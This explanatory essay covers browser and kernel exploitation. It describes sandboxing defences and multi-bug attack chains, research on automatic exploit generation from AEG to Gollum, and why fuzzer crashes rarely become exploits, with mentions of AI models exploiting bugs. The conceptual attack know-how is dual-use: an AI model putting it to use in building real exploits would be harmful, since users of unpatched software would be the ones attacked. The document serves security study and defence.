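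The renderer must then distrust everything the library returns. Suppose an image library reports that it has reached row 900 of a 600-row picture. If the renderer uses that number to work out where to put the next pixels, it writes outside the memory set aside for the picture. RLBox marks such values as tainted, and Firefox won't compile until a programmer has dealt with them. An early version of RLBox increased page loading time by 3% and, while content loaded, memory use by 25%. The programmers' checks can be wrong. In 2026, Mozilla found a gap in the logic for copying values out of the sandbox, one of the bugs listed in its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

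An attacker who controls the JavaScript engine must reach the rest of the renderer before taking over the whole computer, and Chrome's developers decided to obstruct that step. Narayan and colleagues saw little point in sandboxing the engine, because an attacker who controls it can run any script and so already controls the web page. Their reasoning holds if the attacker wants the page's data.

There was good reason to concentrate on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to V8's developers, every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in the renderer, and 60% of those bugs were in V8. Most of these were logic errors that later led to memory corruption. V8's just-in-time (JIT) compiler turns frequently used JavaScript into machine code while the page is running. To make the code fast, it removes checks that appear unnecessary.

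Suppose a script goes through an array of 100 items and converts each to a number. Because the program has just read item 100, the compiler leaves out the bounds check before writing to the same position. But the conversion can run code supplied by the page, and that code can shrink the array to one item. The write then lands far beyond the array's new end. Rewriting the compiler in a memory-safe language would not help, because the compiler can produce this faulty machine code without corrupting its own memory. Memory tagging would not help much either, because tags can leak and V8's shortened pointers have no room for them, so the entire heap would need the same tag.

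The V8 heap sandbox is designed on the assumption that such bugs will occur, and it confines the damage. V8 reserves a terabyte of addresses for the sandbox, places its heap there and replaces raw pointers to data inside the region with 40-bit offsets from the region's start. A terabyte is 2⁴⁰ bytes, so any offset an attacker could write still gives an address inside the region. For data outside, V8 stores a position in a table of pointers. An attacker can switch to a different entry but can't supply a new address, because the table itself is outside the sandbox. According to V8's documentation, bytecode and the data describing compiled code are also kept outside. The sandbox slows typical pages by about 1% or less.

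The V8 sandbox's developers assume that an attacker can already change anything inside the sandbox and may be able to read memory outside it. They count only harmful writes outside as failures. Most failures they had found by 2024 came from older code that relied on a number stored inside the sandbox. For example, a function might make a list outside the sandbox with room for all of an object's properties, then fill it using a second count that an attacker has changed. An ordinary bounds check fixes this, so the developers hope the sandbox will eventually be easier to defend than V8 itself. They added it to Chrome's bug bounty in March 2024, about two years after turning it on by default. *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (saelo, 2024) still listed the difficulty of escaping it as an open question at that point.

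### An attack from web page to kernel

Suppose someone has a bank's website open in desktop Chrome and follows a link to an attacker's page in another tab. The attacker's first bug, in V8's compiler, allows a write past the end of an array, so what the attacker can overwrite depends on what is stored after it.

JIT compilation makes the arrangement of objects in memory hard to predict. V8 compiles a function only after it has run many times, and may do so in the background, so the timing depends on what else the computer is doing. Compiled code may keep an object's values in the processor and never create the object in memory. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) explains that V8 has to create the object later if one of the compiler's assumptions fails. The garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory, also moves objects around. A small change to the script or a new version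 of Chrome can alter the arrangement. The attacker still has a great advantage, because the page can run unlimited JavaScript. It can create thousands of similar objects and repeat a function until V8 compiles it.

If this works, the attacker can read and write throughout the V8 sandbox, but needs a second bug to write outside it. With that bug, and a way past ASLR and control-flow integrity, the attacker can run machine code in the renderer. The attacker still can't reach the bank's cookies, because they belong to another site, or the user's files.

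An attacker needs a third bug to leave the renderer, and there are two main ways out. One is to send a malformed message to a more privileged process, such as the browser process. On a typical desktop this gives the attacker the user's files and the accounts the user is logged into, but full control of the machine takes a fourth bug, in the kernel. The other is to attack the kernel directly through a system call that the filter permits. This takes three bugs instead of four, but works only if the renderer can reach the faulty kernel code.

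Each stage must also work from the access that the previous stage provided. Tests of a single stage often skip this requirement. V8 has a test mode in which a script can change anything inside the sandbox, and Mozilla lets researchers alter Firefox's own code as long as the altered code runs only in a content process. A "sandbox escape" may therefore start from control that the researcher did not need an earlier exploit to get.

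Real attacks follow similar routes. Charrier and colleagues describe an Android chain that used one bug in Chrome's renderer, a second in a graphics library to reach Chrome's graphics process, and a third in the graphics driver. All the browser sandbox escapes they examined from 2025 used parts of a particular operating system or device, rather than a general flaw in the browser's sandbox, so an attacker might need different escapes for different phones.

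### Why kernel bugs are hard to exploit

A kernel attacker often has to work with a heap that every program on the machine uses. After the exploit frees a block, a network packet or another program opening a file can claim it before the exploit puts its own data there. Each processor core usually keeps its own supply of free blocks, so the exploit may also fail if the system moves it to another core. Inside a renderer, there is less interference because the attacker's page causes much of the activity.

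Many kernel bugs are races, which appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way, as when a file name changes after the filter has checked it. The vulnerable moment may last less than a millionth of a second, and the attacker may have to try thousands of times. A failed attempt can be harmless, or it can corrupt the kernel and stop the whole machine. By contrast, a renderer crash usually takes down only one tab, which the user may reload.

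Kernels also vary far more from device to device than copies of the same browser do. People who build Linux choose among thousands of options, some of which change the size of a data structure or the position of its fields. Phone makers add their own drivers. An exploit that changes the right field on one phone may overwrite something else on another, so its author has to prepare for each build or make the exploit work out the layout as it runs.

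### Time, prices and attacks before AI

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the research organisation RAND, has the best figures on how long people took to develop exploits. It uses the records of a private group that collected more than 200 zero-day exploits between 2002 and 2016. For the 159 with usable dates, the median time from finding the vulnerability to having a working exploit was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less, and 10% took more than 90 days.

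The 22-day figure is short partly because the exploit writers were specialists who could often reuse primitives from earlier work, and partly because the count starts after they had found the bug. People in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that finding a bug generally takes longer than writing the exploit. The figures also measure calendar time, so they may include months when an exploit sat untouched until a customer wanted it. The two slowest exploits took two years and two and a half years. Both used heap overflows in Windows and were delayed by reliability problems, and one worked in the laboratory but failed in real use.

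All of this predates site isolation, RLBox and the V8 sandbox. Dolan-Gavitt of the AI security company XBOW estimates that, before language models, a team of four needed six to nine months (24 to 36 person-months) to build a complete Chrome exploit chain. That includes finding several bugs and combining them, so the estimate doesn't contradict RAND's median for single exploits. But it is one practitioner's recollection, and XBOW sells AI hacking tools and benefits if exploit development without AI looks slow.

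Prices are easier to find than working times, but harder to interpret. Google paid XBOW $250,000 in 2026 for a full Chrome chain. At the old pace, that would have been about $7,000 to $10,000 for each month of a specialist's work, before other costs and with no guarantee of success. A private buyer might pay more. *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (blkstone, 2017) quotes a passage in which one firm told RAND that its prices were three to five times those on the public list of Zerodium, a company that bought exploits.

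Ablon and Bogart concluded that labour accounts for less than half of an exploit's price, and that most of the price reflects the exploit's value to the buyer and the lack of alternatives. The FBI reportedly paid about $1 million for a way into a single iPhone, and Ablon and Bogart think the urgency of the case probably raised the price. A high price can therefore mean that very few people can build the exploit, that somebody badly wants it, or both. Scarcity is some evidence of difficulty, but a price can't be converted into months of work. A bounty is weaker evidence than a price, because the software's maker sets it in advance and may set it too low to attract the people who could earn it.

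Counts of zero-days exploited in real attacks are an imperfect measure of how well defences work. Google's analysts recorded 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, well down from 2021 and 2022, while operating systems accounted for 44%. Charrier and colleagues take the fall as a sign that browser defences are working, but add that attackers have become better at hiding, which would also produce a fall. The totals count bugs rather than attacks, and several of the exploit chains found in 2025 contained three or more bugs. A defence that forces attackers to use an extra bug can therefore raise the count even if the number of attacks stays the same.

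## Programs that wrote exploits automatically, 2008 to 2019

In 2012, Ubuntu Linux's bug database listed more than 90,000 open bugs. Developers could not fix them all at once, so they needed to know which ones an attacker could exploit (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, 2012). The surest way to find out was to write an exploit, which often took a specialist weeks. From 2008, researchers tried to automate this work. Most of their systems relied on symbolic execution, a technique for testing software.

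### Solving for the input

A symbolic execution tool treats a program's input as an unknown, *x*, instead of a particular value such as 7, and builds formulas for what the program does to it. Wherever the program tests something and branches, the tool follows both sides and records the condition for taking each. A path is one route through the program, and its conditions together describe every input that would follow it. A solver then looks for a value of *x* that meets all of a path's conditions.

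*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) gives a small example of an integer overflow. A program reads a number *x*, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and sets aside that many bytes of memory. It stores numbers in 32 bits, so a sum that reaches 2³² wraps round to zero. If *x* is 2³² − 2, the program sets aside no memory, and anything it later writes there may corrupt other memory. A solver can find this input directly from the conditions that *x* is even and that the wrapped value of *x* + 2 is not greater than *x*. Two odd inputs, 2³² − 3 and 2³² − 1, also cause the fault. A fuzzer that picked numbers at random would hit one of the three about once in 1.4 billion tries.

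To get an exploit, the tool adds conditions that describe the attacker's goal. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, write the whole problem as

Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true

where ε is the input. The first part requires ε to trigger the bug, and the second requires it to give the attacker control. For a simple stack overflow, the second part means that the attacker's instructions are in memory and the return address points to them. Any solution is an exploit, as long as the formulas describe the program and its memory correctly.

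The difficulty is the number of paths. A cinema booking form that separately checks whether the customer is a student, is a member and wants an aisle seat has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. A program with *k* independent branches has up to 2ᵏ paths. Ten branches give 1,024 paths, and forty give about 1.1 trillion, which would take 35 years to check at a thousand a second. Loops add more paths. If a program copies a name character by character until the text ends, every possible length is a separate path, so *S* possible lengths and *k* branches can give *S* × 2ᵏ paths.

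### From patches and crashes to working exploits

Brumley and colleagues used patches to narrow the search. Developers often fix this kind of bug by adding a missing check. In the example above, the check would be that the sum is greater than *x*. An input that fails the new check will probably trigger the bug in the old version. Their system compared the patched and unpatched versions, solved for an input that failed a new check, and tested that input on the unpatched program.

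Brumley and colleagues' patch-based method worked on five Microsoft programs, and for three of the bugs they knew of no public exploit. The fastest case took under 30 seconds, including the time to compare the patched and unpatched versions. They warned that whoever received a patch first could attack everyone still waiting for it. At the time, Windows Update took about 24 hours to reach 80% of computers.

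However, they counted any input that broke a safety rule as an exploit. One of the five inputs exposed protected files on a web server and another froze the machine. The other three initially only crashed the program, and the researchers had to repeat those attacks until the memory layout happened to match the one the exploit needed. Errata Security objected in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that real exploits take many steps and that the system automated only one of them. The number of paths was also a problem. For the bug that froze the machine, the solver took 23 seconds on a formula covering 496 paths, but it ran out of memory when the researchers included one more procedure, which raised the number to 10,416.

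The security researcher Sean Heelan went further in his master's dissertation. His blog post summarising it, *Game Over! Thank you for playing Academia* (Heelan, 2009), describes a system that changes an input known to crash a program until the program runs the attacker's instructions. The system handled overflows that corrupted a return address, a function pointer or the destination of a write, and one of its test cases was a bug in a large server application. According to the dissertation's opening chapter, which the blogger rajeshdon79 (2010) reposted as *MSc Computer Science Dissertation*, ASLR was the only defence that could be on, and a person had to supply the instructions that the exploit would run.

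AEG, which Brumley also worked on, was the first system to both find the bug and write the exploit. It reduced the number of paths by making assumptions about the input. If every input has the maximum length, the copying loop contributes one path instead of one for each possible length, so a program with ten branches and 500 possible lengths has 1,024 paths rather than 512,000. If every input starts with the same few characters, as many web requests do, AEG can also skip the branches that test those characters. However, it misses any exploit that breaks the assumption, such as one that relies on a malformed opening.

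Avgerinos and colleagues used AEG to generate 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, in just under two minutes each on average. AEG ran each exploit to check whether it opened a shell, a prompt from which the attacker can run any command. Fourteen exploits used stack overflows. The other two used format string bugs, in which a program treats the user's text as a template for its output, so special codes in the text can make it read or write memory. AEG generated ten of the exploits without hints. Five required some information about the input, such as that an email address contains an @ sign. For the last, which attacked a small web server, the researchers supplied a complete request that included 880 copies of the letter A.

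Two of the bugs were zero-days, but both involved settings that a user passes to a program on the same machine, so they were of limited use to an attacker. Only two of the 16 exploits worked over a network. AEG needed the program's source code, and its developers did not try to get past ASLR or non-executable memory. AEG ran the program to measure where the buffer and the return address were. Starting the program with a longer command could move them, so AEG had to correct for that.

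Mayhem, from the same group, needed only the compiled program. Cha and colleagues used it to exploit 29 programs, 22 on Linux and 7 on Windows XP, taking between two seconds and nearly four hours for each. Two of the bugs were zero-days. Mayhem kept unfinished execution paths in memory until space ran short, then saved some to disk. This kept it from running out of memory without restarting the program for every path, which would have repeated a great deal of work.

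All 29 exploits again used stack overflows or format string bugs. They relied on injected instructions, so non-executable memory would have blocked them. For ten of the programs, including six of the seven on Windows, Cha and colleagues gave Mayhem an input that already caused a crash. They then used six programs to test how much of the crashing input Mayhem needed. For most of the six, removing a single character could stop Mayhem from finding the bug within the time limit.

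### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the biggest public test of this work, the Cyber Grand Challenge. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) describes the qualifying round in June 2015, in which each team's system received the same 131 programs and had to find and fix their flaws without human help. The best seven competed for nearly $4 million in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Each system had to prove that programs were vulnerable, patch its own copies and keep them running.

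A later version of Mayhem won the $2 million first prize in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge (Linux Today, *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem*), although TechBeacon reported that it crashed and did nothing for most of the last part of the contest. DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem would be the first machine to play in the hacking tournament for human teams at the DEF CON conference. The *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) examines Mayhem and the third-placed system, Mechanical Phish, and covers both fuzzing and symbolic execution. A fuzzer can run a program far faster than a symbolic tool can analyse it, and the symbolic tool's solver can then help the fuzzer get past branches that random inputs rarely pass.

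In the final, machines found, exploited and patched bugs in unfamiliar programs without help. But the programs ran on DECREE, an operating system DARPA had built for the contest with only seven system calls. AEG's developers had needed to support about 70 to analyse ordinary Linux programs, because a symbolic tool needs a model of what each call might return. DECREE therefore removed much of the difficulty of analysing real software.

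Heelan returned to the subject in 2016 and reviewed the contest's systems along with earlier research. Almost all of them still targeted stack overflows. None dealt with ASLR or information leaks, or attacked browsers, other language interpreters or kernels. *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters* attributes these limits to a design that all the systems shared. Each looked for an input that overwrote a return address or something similar, then used a solver to turn that input into an exploit in one step. Human exploit writers usually throw away most of the crashing input once they understand the bug, and use the bug as one part of a longer program.

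### Arranging the heap by search

A crashing input is often not enough to exploit a heap overflow, because the attacker has to arrange the heap first. In the cinema program, that might mean making and cancelling bookings until the right two blocks are side by side. Conditions collected along the crashing path don't help with this, because the actions that rearrange the heap may be in a different part of the program. Heelan made this point in 2009 and predicted that research on software testing would probably never solve the problem, because testers didn't need to.

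Exploit writers usually arranged the heap by hand, which took detailed knowledge of the allocator and of how the program used it (*Heap Layout Optimisation for Exploitation*, Black Hat Europe, 2017). *Automatic Heap Layout Manipulation for Exploitation* (2018), by Heelan and colleagues, presented the first automatic method. Their tool, SHRIKE, worked on the interpreter for PHP, a language that many websites use. It took fragments of code from the interpreter's test scripts, used a fuzzer to vary them, and recorded how they affected the heap. It then tried random sequences of fragments and measured the distance between the block that overflowed and the block the attacker wanted to corrupt.

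SHRIKE did not require knowledge of how the allocator worked, but a person still had to write the rest of the exploit. This person wrote an incomplete script, marked where the tool could add code, and specified how far apart the two heap blocks should be. They could then test an idea without first spending hours arranging the heap.

In *Gollum*, Heelan, Melham and Kroening (2019) automated more of the process and reported exploits for ten vulnerabilities in the PHP and Python interpreters, five of which had no public exploit. They gave the system the vulnerabilities, and it searched for objects to corrupt and for the primitives that corrupting them would provide. Arranging the heap was the slowest step, so Gollum left it until last. It first ran the interpreter with a special allocator that provided any layout on request, and looked for an exploit that would work with that layout. It tried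 to produce the same layout with the real allocator only after it had found an exploit.

For that last step, Gollum used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the sequences that bring the two blocks closest together and makes new ones by combining and altering them. This worked much better than SHRIKE's random search. An attacker who can run scripts in an interpreter is in a similar position to one whose web page runs in a browser, so interpreters were more realistic targets than the small command-line tools of 2011. Heelan's research still left out ASLR, information leaks and kernels, though other researchers were starting to study kernels.

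### What search could not supply

By 2019, programs could do several parts of an exploit writer's job. Given a path to a suitable bug and a known memory layout, a solver could work out which bytes to send. A search could often place two blocks of memory next to each other. In a 2012 paper, Heelan and two other researchers had concluded that solvers handled precisely stated problems well. The difficulty was building a model of the program with enough information to state the right problem.

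Search also needs a way to tell whether one attempt is better than the last. For heap layout, the distance between two blocks is an excellent score. No comparable score existed for partial progress towards an exploit, so Heelan thought fuzzing could not solve the whole problem at once. Dividing the work into stages made it possible to score each one, but Heelan had to choose the stages. They suited heap overflows in interpreters, and exploiting a race condition in a kernel would require different ones.

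An attacker who can change only the lowest byte of a pointer can move it a short distance, but not to any address they choose. A person would look through the data within reach for something interesting. In 2009, Heelan asked how a program could recognise what was interesting. The program would have to track how the software later used every value in range, and each possible change might send the software down a different path. A person, by contrast, can often guess from a variable's name or purpose that it controls who may log in. In the slides for *Applying Taint Analysis and Theorem Proving to Exploit Development*, Heelan (2010) listed creativity as one of the two main talents that exploit writing requires.

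None of these systems could plan a chain of several exploits against a modern browser. Jin, Fu and Li (2025) judged in *Good News for Script Kiddies?* that there was still no general, easy-to-use technique for generating exploits automatically, because existing methods worked only on particular targets or types of bug and took considerable expertise to use. Heelan had expected progress to come from templates in which automatic tools solved some parts and people filled in the rest. In 2026, Heelan tried giving the whole job to language models.

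## Why most crashes found by fuzzers never became exploits

Fuzzers were finding tens of thousands of bugs while researchers were automating exploits for a few dozen. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and records the ones that crash it, so it produces proofs of concept rather than exploits. Few of those crashes became exploits, partly because many of the bugs were weak and partly because hardly anyone tried.

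### How fuzzers find crashes

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning they record which parts of the program each input reaches. They start from sample inputs and change them at random. If a changed input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. Suppose a program checks three bytes in turn, and each check passes for only one of 256 values. Guessing all three at once takes about 16.8 million tries on average. A fuzzer that keeps each partial success needs about 256 tries per check, or 768 in all, provided it changes the right byte each time.

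Many memory errors don't crash anything. A program that reads one byte past the end of a block usually gets whatever is there and carries on. Developers therefore fuzz builds that include sanitizers, which are checks that the compiler adds to the program. An address sanitizer puts guard zones around blocks of memory, records which addresses the program may currently use, and reports any access to a forbidden one. Fuzzing systems normally stop the program at the first such error, because everything after it happens in a corrupted state. The title of the bug report, such as "use-after-free read", therefore describes only the first symptom.

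Google runs several of the largest fuzzing systems, including OSS-Fuzz, which tests open-source software. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that after five months the system was running 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. By May 2025, OSS-Fuzz had helped fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. ClusterFuzz, which runs the fuzzers for OSS-Fuzz, had also found about 27,000 bugs in Google's own software, including Chrome, by February 2023.

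Google's syzbot runs a fuzzer called syzkaller on the Linux kernel around the clock. Syzkaller generates sequences of system calls from handwritten descriptions of what each call accepts. *Syzbot BoF* (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at more than 13,500 reported bugs since 2017. The number of crashes is far higher, because syzbot merges similar-looking crashes into one bug for as long as that bug is open.

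### How many vulnerabilities have known exploits

The best-known statistics start from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) checked 75,807 CVE entries against two common collections of public exploits. Over six years, 3,164 entries (4.2%) got public exploit code, nearly all within a year. Half of those exploits appeared within two days of the vulnerability's publication, but the mean was 91 days because some took far longer.

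Few disclosed vulnerabilities are known to have been used in attacks. In *cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps*, the security company Tenable examined the 63,862 vulnerabilities disclosed between January 2024 and September 2025. It found public exploit code for 1,665 of them (2.6%) and documented attacks for 314 (0.5%). Both shares will probably rise, since attackers had had only weeks to work on the newest vulnerabilities.

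An estimate of how many vulnerabilities are exploited depends on the period it covers as much as on the denominator. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) estimated the probability that attackers would exploit a vulnerability within twelve months of its disclosure. The version in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), built on 6.4 million observed exploit attempts, covers only the 30 days after each prediction. A vulnerability can therefore get a low score from the later system and still be likely to be attacked eventually.

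None of these figures measures the share of fuzzer crashes that someone could exploit. The CVE list includes many kinds of bug that fuzzers don't look for, and most syzbot bugs never get a CVE number. Private exploits, like the ones in RAND's study, are also missing from public collections.

### Where a crash leads nowhere

Some faults give an attacker nothing beyond a crash. Kernel developers put self-checks in their code, and syzbot reports the ones that fail. Syzbot's *Monthly bpf report (Jul 2026)* lists one failure that the fuzzer had triggered 1,211 times. The check failed because some code looked up which processor core it was running on at a moment when it might be moved to another. The mistake is worth fixing, but the title of the bug report doesn't mention memory corruption.

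Another common fault is following a pointer whose value is zero. Modern systems normally keep nothing at that address, so the processor stops the program. In *FUZE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied 15 kernel vulnerabilities catalogued as use-after-frees and found that one was really this kind of fault and could only crash the machine.

Real memory corruption may be useless too if the attacker can't control it. Wu and colleagues describe a race in the kernel's networking code whose proof of concept makes the kernel write the address of a new object into a freed block. The kernel determines both that address and the location of the block. In *KOOBE*, Chen, Zou and colleagues examined 17 bugs that let an attacker write past the end of a block in the kernel's heap. In one, the excess data was so short that it reached only the unused padding at the end of the block. In another, a length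 calculation wrapped round to an enormous number, and the kernel overwrote everything in its path.

An exploit usually also needs the program to keep working after the fault, so that the attacker can use what the bug provided. Two of the 17 bugs occurred inside loops that never ended, so the kernel hung. Even if the program survives, the attacker may have no further chance to interact with it. Someone attacking a kernel can make a system call and use the result to choose the next one, but many command-line programs take all their input at once, so the attacker has to plan every step in advance.

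Sometimes an attacker can't reach the faulty code. Chen and colleagues excluded one syzbot bug because only a user with full control of the machine could trigger it, and another because it required a kernel memory allocation to fail at a particular moment. A fuzzer can force that failure artificially, but an attacker would have trouble causing it.

The build that a fuzzer tests also differs from the one people use. Syzbot's kernels can stop at a warning, whereas ordinary kernels log it and continue. A one-byte overread that stops a sanitizer build may have no visible effect in the released program. But a sanitizer would also stop most exploits at their first bad access, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the OSS-Fuzz programs without sanitizers before asking AI agents to exploit them. A crash that appears only in a test build can still point to a serious bug, as with the V8 assertion failure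 that GPT-5.4 turned into code execution.

Heap layout can stop an attacker from exploiting an otherwise useful write. One of the bugs in *KOOBE* overwrites the eight bytes just after its block, so the attacker needs a neighbouring object that starts with a valuable pointer. Linux groups blocks by size and normally hands out fresh ones in address order, which lets an attacker arrange the right neighbours. Some kernels shuffle that order, so the attacker can't be sure what the write will hit.

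Other defences, such as KASLR, force the attacker to find a second bug. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found many kernel bugs that an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, the model had not exploited any of them remotely, which the paper attributes to the kernel's layered defences.

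Often nobody has a reason to turn a crash into an exploit. A developer who receives a crash report can fix the bug without finding out what an attacker could do with it, and once the fix is out, an exploit is worth less. Chen and colleagues wrote exploits for four bugs that had no CVE number and no public documentation.

### A few stray bytes in FFmpeg

Several of these obstacles apply to a bug that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world, but this bug had been exposed for 16 years.

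In the H.264 video format, each frame consists of one or more slices, which are runs of 16-by-16-pixel squares. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a square, it sometimes has to look at the square next to it, but only if both belong to the same slice. To check this, FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each position belongs to. Each entry is a 16-bit number from 0 to 65,535, and FFmpeg first sets every entry to 65,535 to mean "no slice". It numbers the slices with a 32-bit counter, which FFmpeg doesn't cap.

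An attacker can make a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0. When FFmpeg handles a square in slice 65,535 at the edge of the picture, it looks up a neighbour that doesn't exist and finds 65,535 in the table. It therefore treats the neighbour as part of the same slice and writes a few bytes outside the proper block of heap memory. If the sanitizer is on, it stops the program.

FFmpeg's developers introduced the ambiguous marker in 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, so the slice numbers never clash with the marker. Fuzzers may have missed the bug partly because they were guided by code coverage. A frame with 60,000 slices can run the same code as a frame with ten, so a coverage-guided fuzzer would not count the larger number as progress.

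Carlini and colleagues didn't rate the bug as critical and thought it would be challenging to turn into a working exploit. Overwriting a few bytes is useful only if the write can reach something valuable in memory. The attacker has to place that target there using only the contents of a video file, and usually gets no information back. Even if the bug could leak an address, the leak would be of little help against ASLR because the attacker has already sent the file.

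That is a judgement about difficulty, however, and bugs with even smaller writes have proved exploitable. One in Chen and colleagues' collection writes a single zero byte past the end of a block. The byte can land on a reference counter, which records how many parts of the kernel are using an object. If the count becomes too low, the kernel frees the object while something still needs it, which gives the attacker a use-after-free. The size of a write is therefore a poor guide to exploitability by itself. The case doesn't show whether the FFmpeg bug is exploitable, though, because a kernel attacker has far more freedom to arrange this than someone who can only send a video.

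### Serious bugs behind minor reports

A fuzzer's proof of concept shows one way to trigger a bug, but other ways may be much more useful to an attacker. Wu and colleagues built FUZE to look for them in kernel use-after-free bugs. The tool finds the interval between when the kernel frees a block of memory and when it wrongly uses that block again. It then tries other system calls in that interval and uses symbolic execution to work out which could give an attacker control.

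One extra system call was enough to make the networking race exploitable, even though the attacker could choose neither the value nor the location. The call made the kernel take a function pointer from the freed block, which an attacker could by then have filled with chosen data. With FUZE's help, Wu and colleagues exploited 10 of their 15 vulnerabilities despite a processor feature that stops the kernel from running code in an ordinary program's memory. Only 5 of the 15 had public exploits that got past this feature.

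The researchers turned KASLR off. FUZE did much worse against a related feature that also stops the kernel from reading or writing data in ordinary programs' memory, producing exploits that could get past it for only 3 of the 15 vulnerabilities.

KOOBE works on heap overflows. Its fuzzer keeps an input that lets the bug write further, write more bytes or write different values, even if the input reaches no new code. One public proof of concept could write only a fixed number that looked useless. Three more system calls each controlled a different part of that number, and together they let the attacker choose it. An ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer would probably have discarded the combination, because it had already run each call separately. KOOBE needed this kind of search for four of the bugs, and standard syzkaller produced nothing suitable for any of them in 12 hours.

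Chen and colleagues produced exploits for 11 of the 17 bugs, compared with 5 that had public exploits. For nearly all of the 11, success meant taking control of the kernel's execution, and defeating KASLR would still require a separate leak. The 17 exclude eight syzbot reports without code to reproduce the bug, so the success rate for a random syzbot report would be lower.

*SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2021) provides the broadest evidence. The study collected 1,170 syzbot bugs whose reports suggested a low risk, such as a bad read, a warning or a failed self-check. Its system lets the kernel continue past the first error where possible, tries related system calls on bugs that already have a fix, and then uses symbolic execution on the code that follows. It assumes the attacker can fill the freed or neighbouring memory with chosen data. It counts an effect as high-risk if the kernel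 makes a bad write, follows a corrupted function pointer or frees the wrong memory.

| First symptom in the report | Bugs analysed | With a high-risk effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-after-free or out-of-bounds read | 287 | 137 | 48% |
| Invalid memory access or serious failed self-check | 298 | 21 | 7% |
| Warning or information message | 585 | 25 | 4% |
| All | 1,170 | 183 | 16% |

Of the 183 bugs, 173 allowed some kind of write and 42 let the attacker influence a function pointer. Zou and colleagues don't claim that all of them are exploitable, because an attacker would still have to arrange the heap and get past the kernel's defences. They demonstrated control over the kernel's execution in three cases they sampled. The system also misses some effects, so the true share of minor-looking bugs that someone could exploit could be lower or higher than 16%. The table shows that a bad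 read deserves much more suspicion than a warning.

A bug in ipset, a part of Linux that stores lists of network addresses, shows how a report can understate the danger. One kind of list covers a continuous range and uses one bit per address. When a user adds an address, the kernel checks that it lies within the range, then rounds it down to the start of its network block. The rounded address can fall below the start of the range, but the kernel rechecks only the upper limit.

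In November 2024, the fuzzer syzkaller found that the Linux kernel could read memory outside the bounds of a list. The report described the bug only as an out-of-bounds read because the sanitizer had flagged only the first bad access. But the kernel immediately writes to the same faulty position, which lets an attacker set or clear single bits outside the list. Mythos Preview later used the bug to get full control of a test machine, though the attack requires a network administration privilege that most hardened machines deny to ordinary users.

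### Weak bugs and missing people

The six bugs that Chen and colleagues failed to exploit help separate the two explanations. In five, the obstacle was in the bug itself: the runaway copy, the two endless loops, the write into padding, and a write so far out of bounds that it crashed the kernel at once. Better tools or more time probably wouldn't have helped, although the researchers caution that their fuzzer may have missed some of what a bug can do. In the sixth, the researchers lacked knowledge that a person or program could acquire. KOOBE found objects that looked suitable to corrupt, but they didn't know how to make the kernel create and use those objects.

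People also misjudge which defences apply. Carlini and colleagues at first thought a stack canary might make a 17-year-old overflow in the FreeBSD operating system unexploitable. The compiler setting used for FreeBSD's kernel adds canaries only to functions that contain arrays of characters, but this buffer was an array of integers, so the function had no canary. They noticed this only because Mythos Preview had tried to exploit the bug.

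Bugs found by fuzzers may be harder to exploit, on average, than those people choose to report. Wang and colleagues found that AI agents exploited V8 bugs from ClusterFuzz less often than those from human reporters. Even so, there was a severe shortage of people to write exploits. In mid-2021, syzbot was reporting more than two new bugs a day, or over 900 a year. If each had taken RAND's median of 22 days to exploit, trying them all would have occupied about 55 specialists all year round. Developers couldn't even fix the bugs as fast as syzbot reported them, and each fix took 51 days on average.

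Kernel developers still disagree about how to use their limited time. In a July 2026 mailing-list reply, *Policy regarding linux-next only changes*, Tetsuo Handa quoted another developer, Theodore Tso, suggesting that syzbot should help people be more selective about which bugs to fix. Handa objected that a minor bug can stop the fuzzer from finding critical ones elsewhere, so developers can't simply ignore it.

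Being selective also depends on judging the danger correctly. Zou and colleagues found that developers fixed out-of-bounds writes in 29 days on average but took 89 days to fix out-of-bounds reads, nearly half of which may be more serious than they appear. One misjudged bug was a use-after-free that syzbot reported in the Linux kernel, later numbered CVE-2019-2215. Linux developers fixed it within 52 days, but nobody recognised it as a security problem, and the fix took more than a year to reach Android phones. Google realised how serious the bug was only after catching attackers using it, by which time it could give them full control of most Android devices.

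## Language models that found bugs but rarely exploited them, 2023 to early 2026

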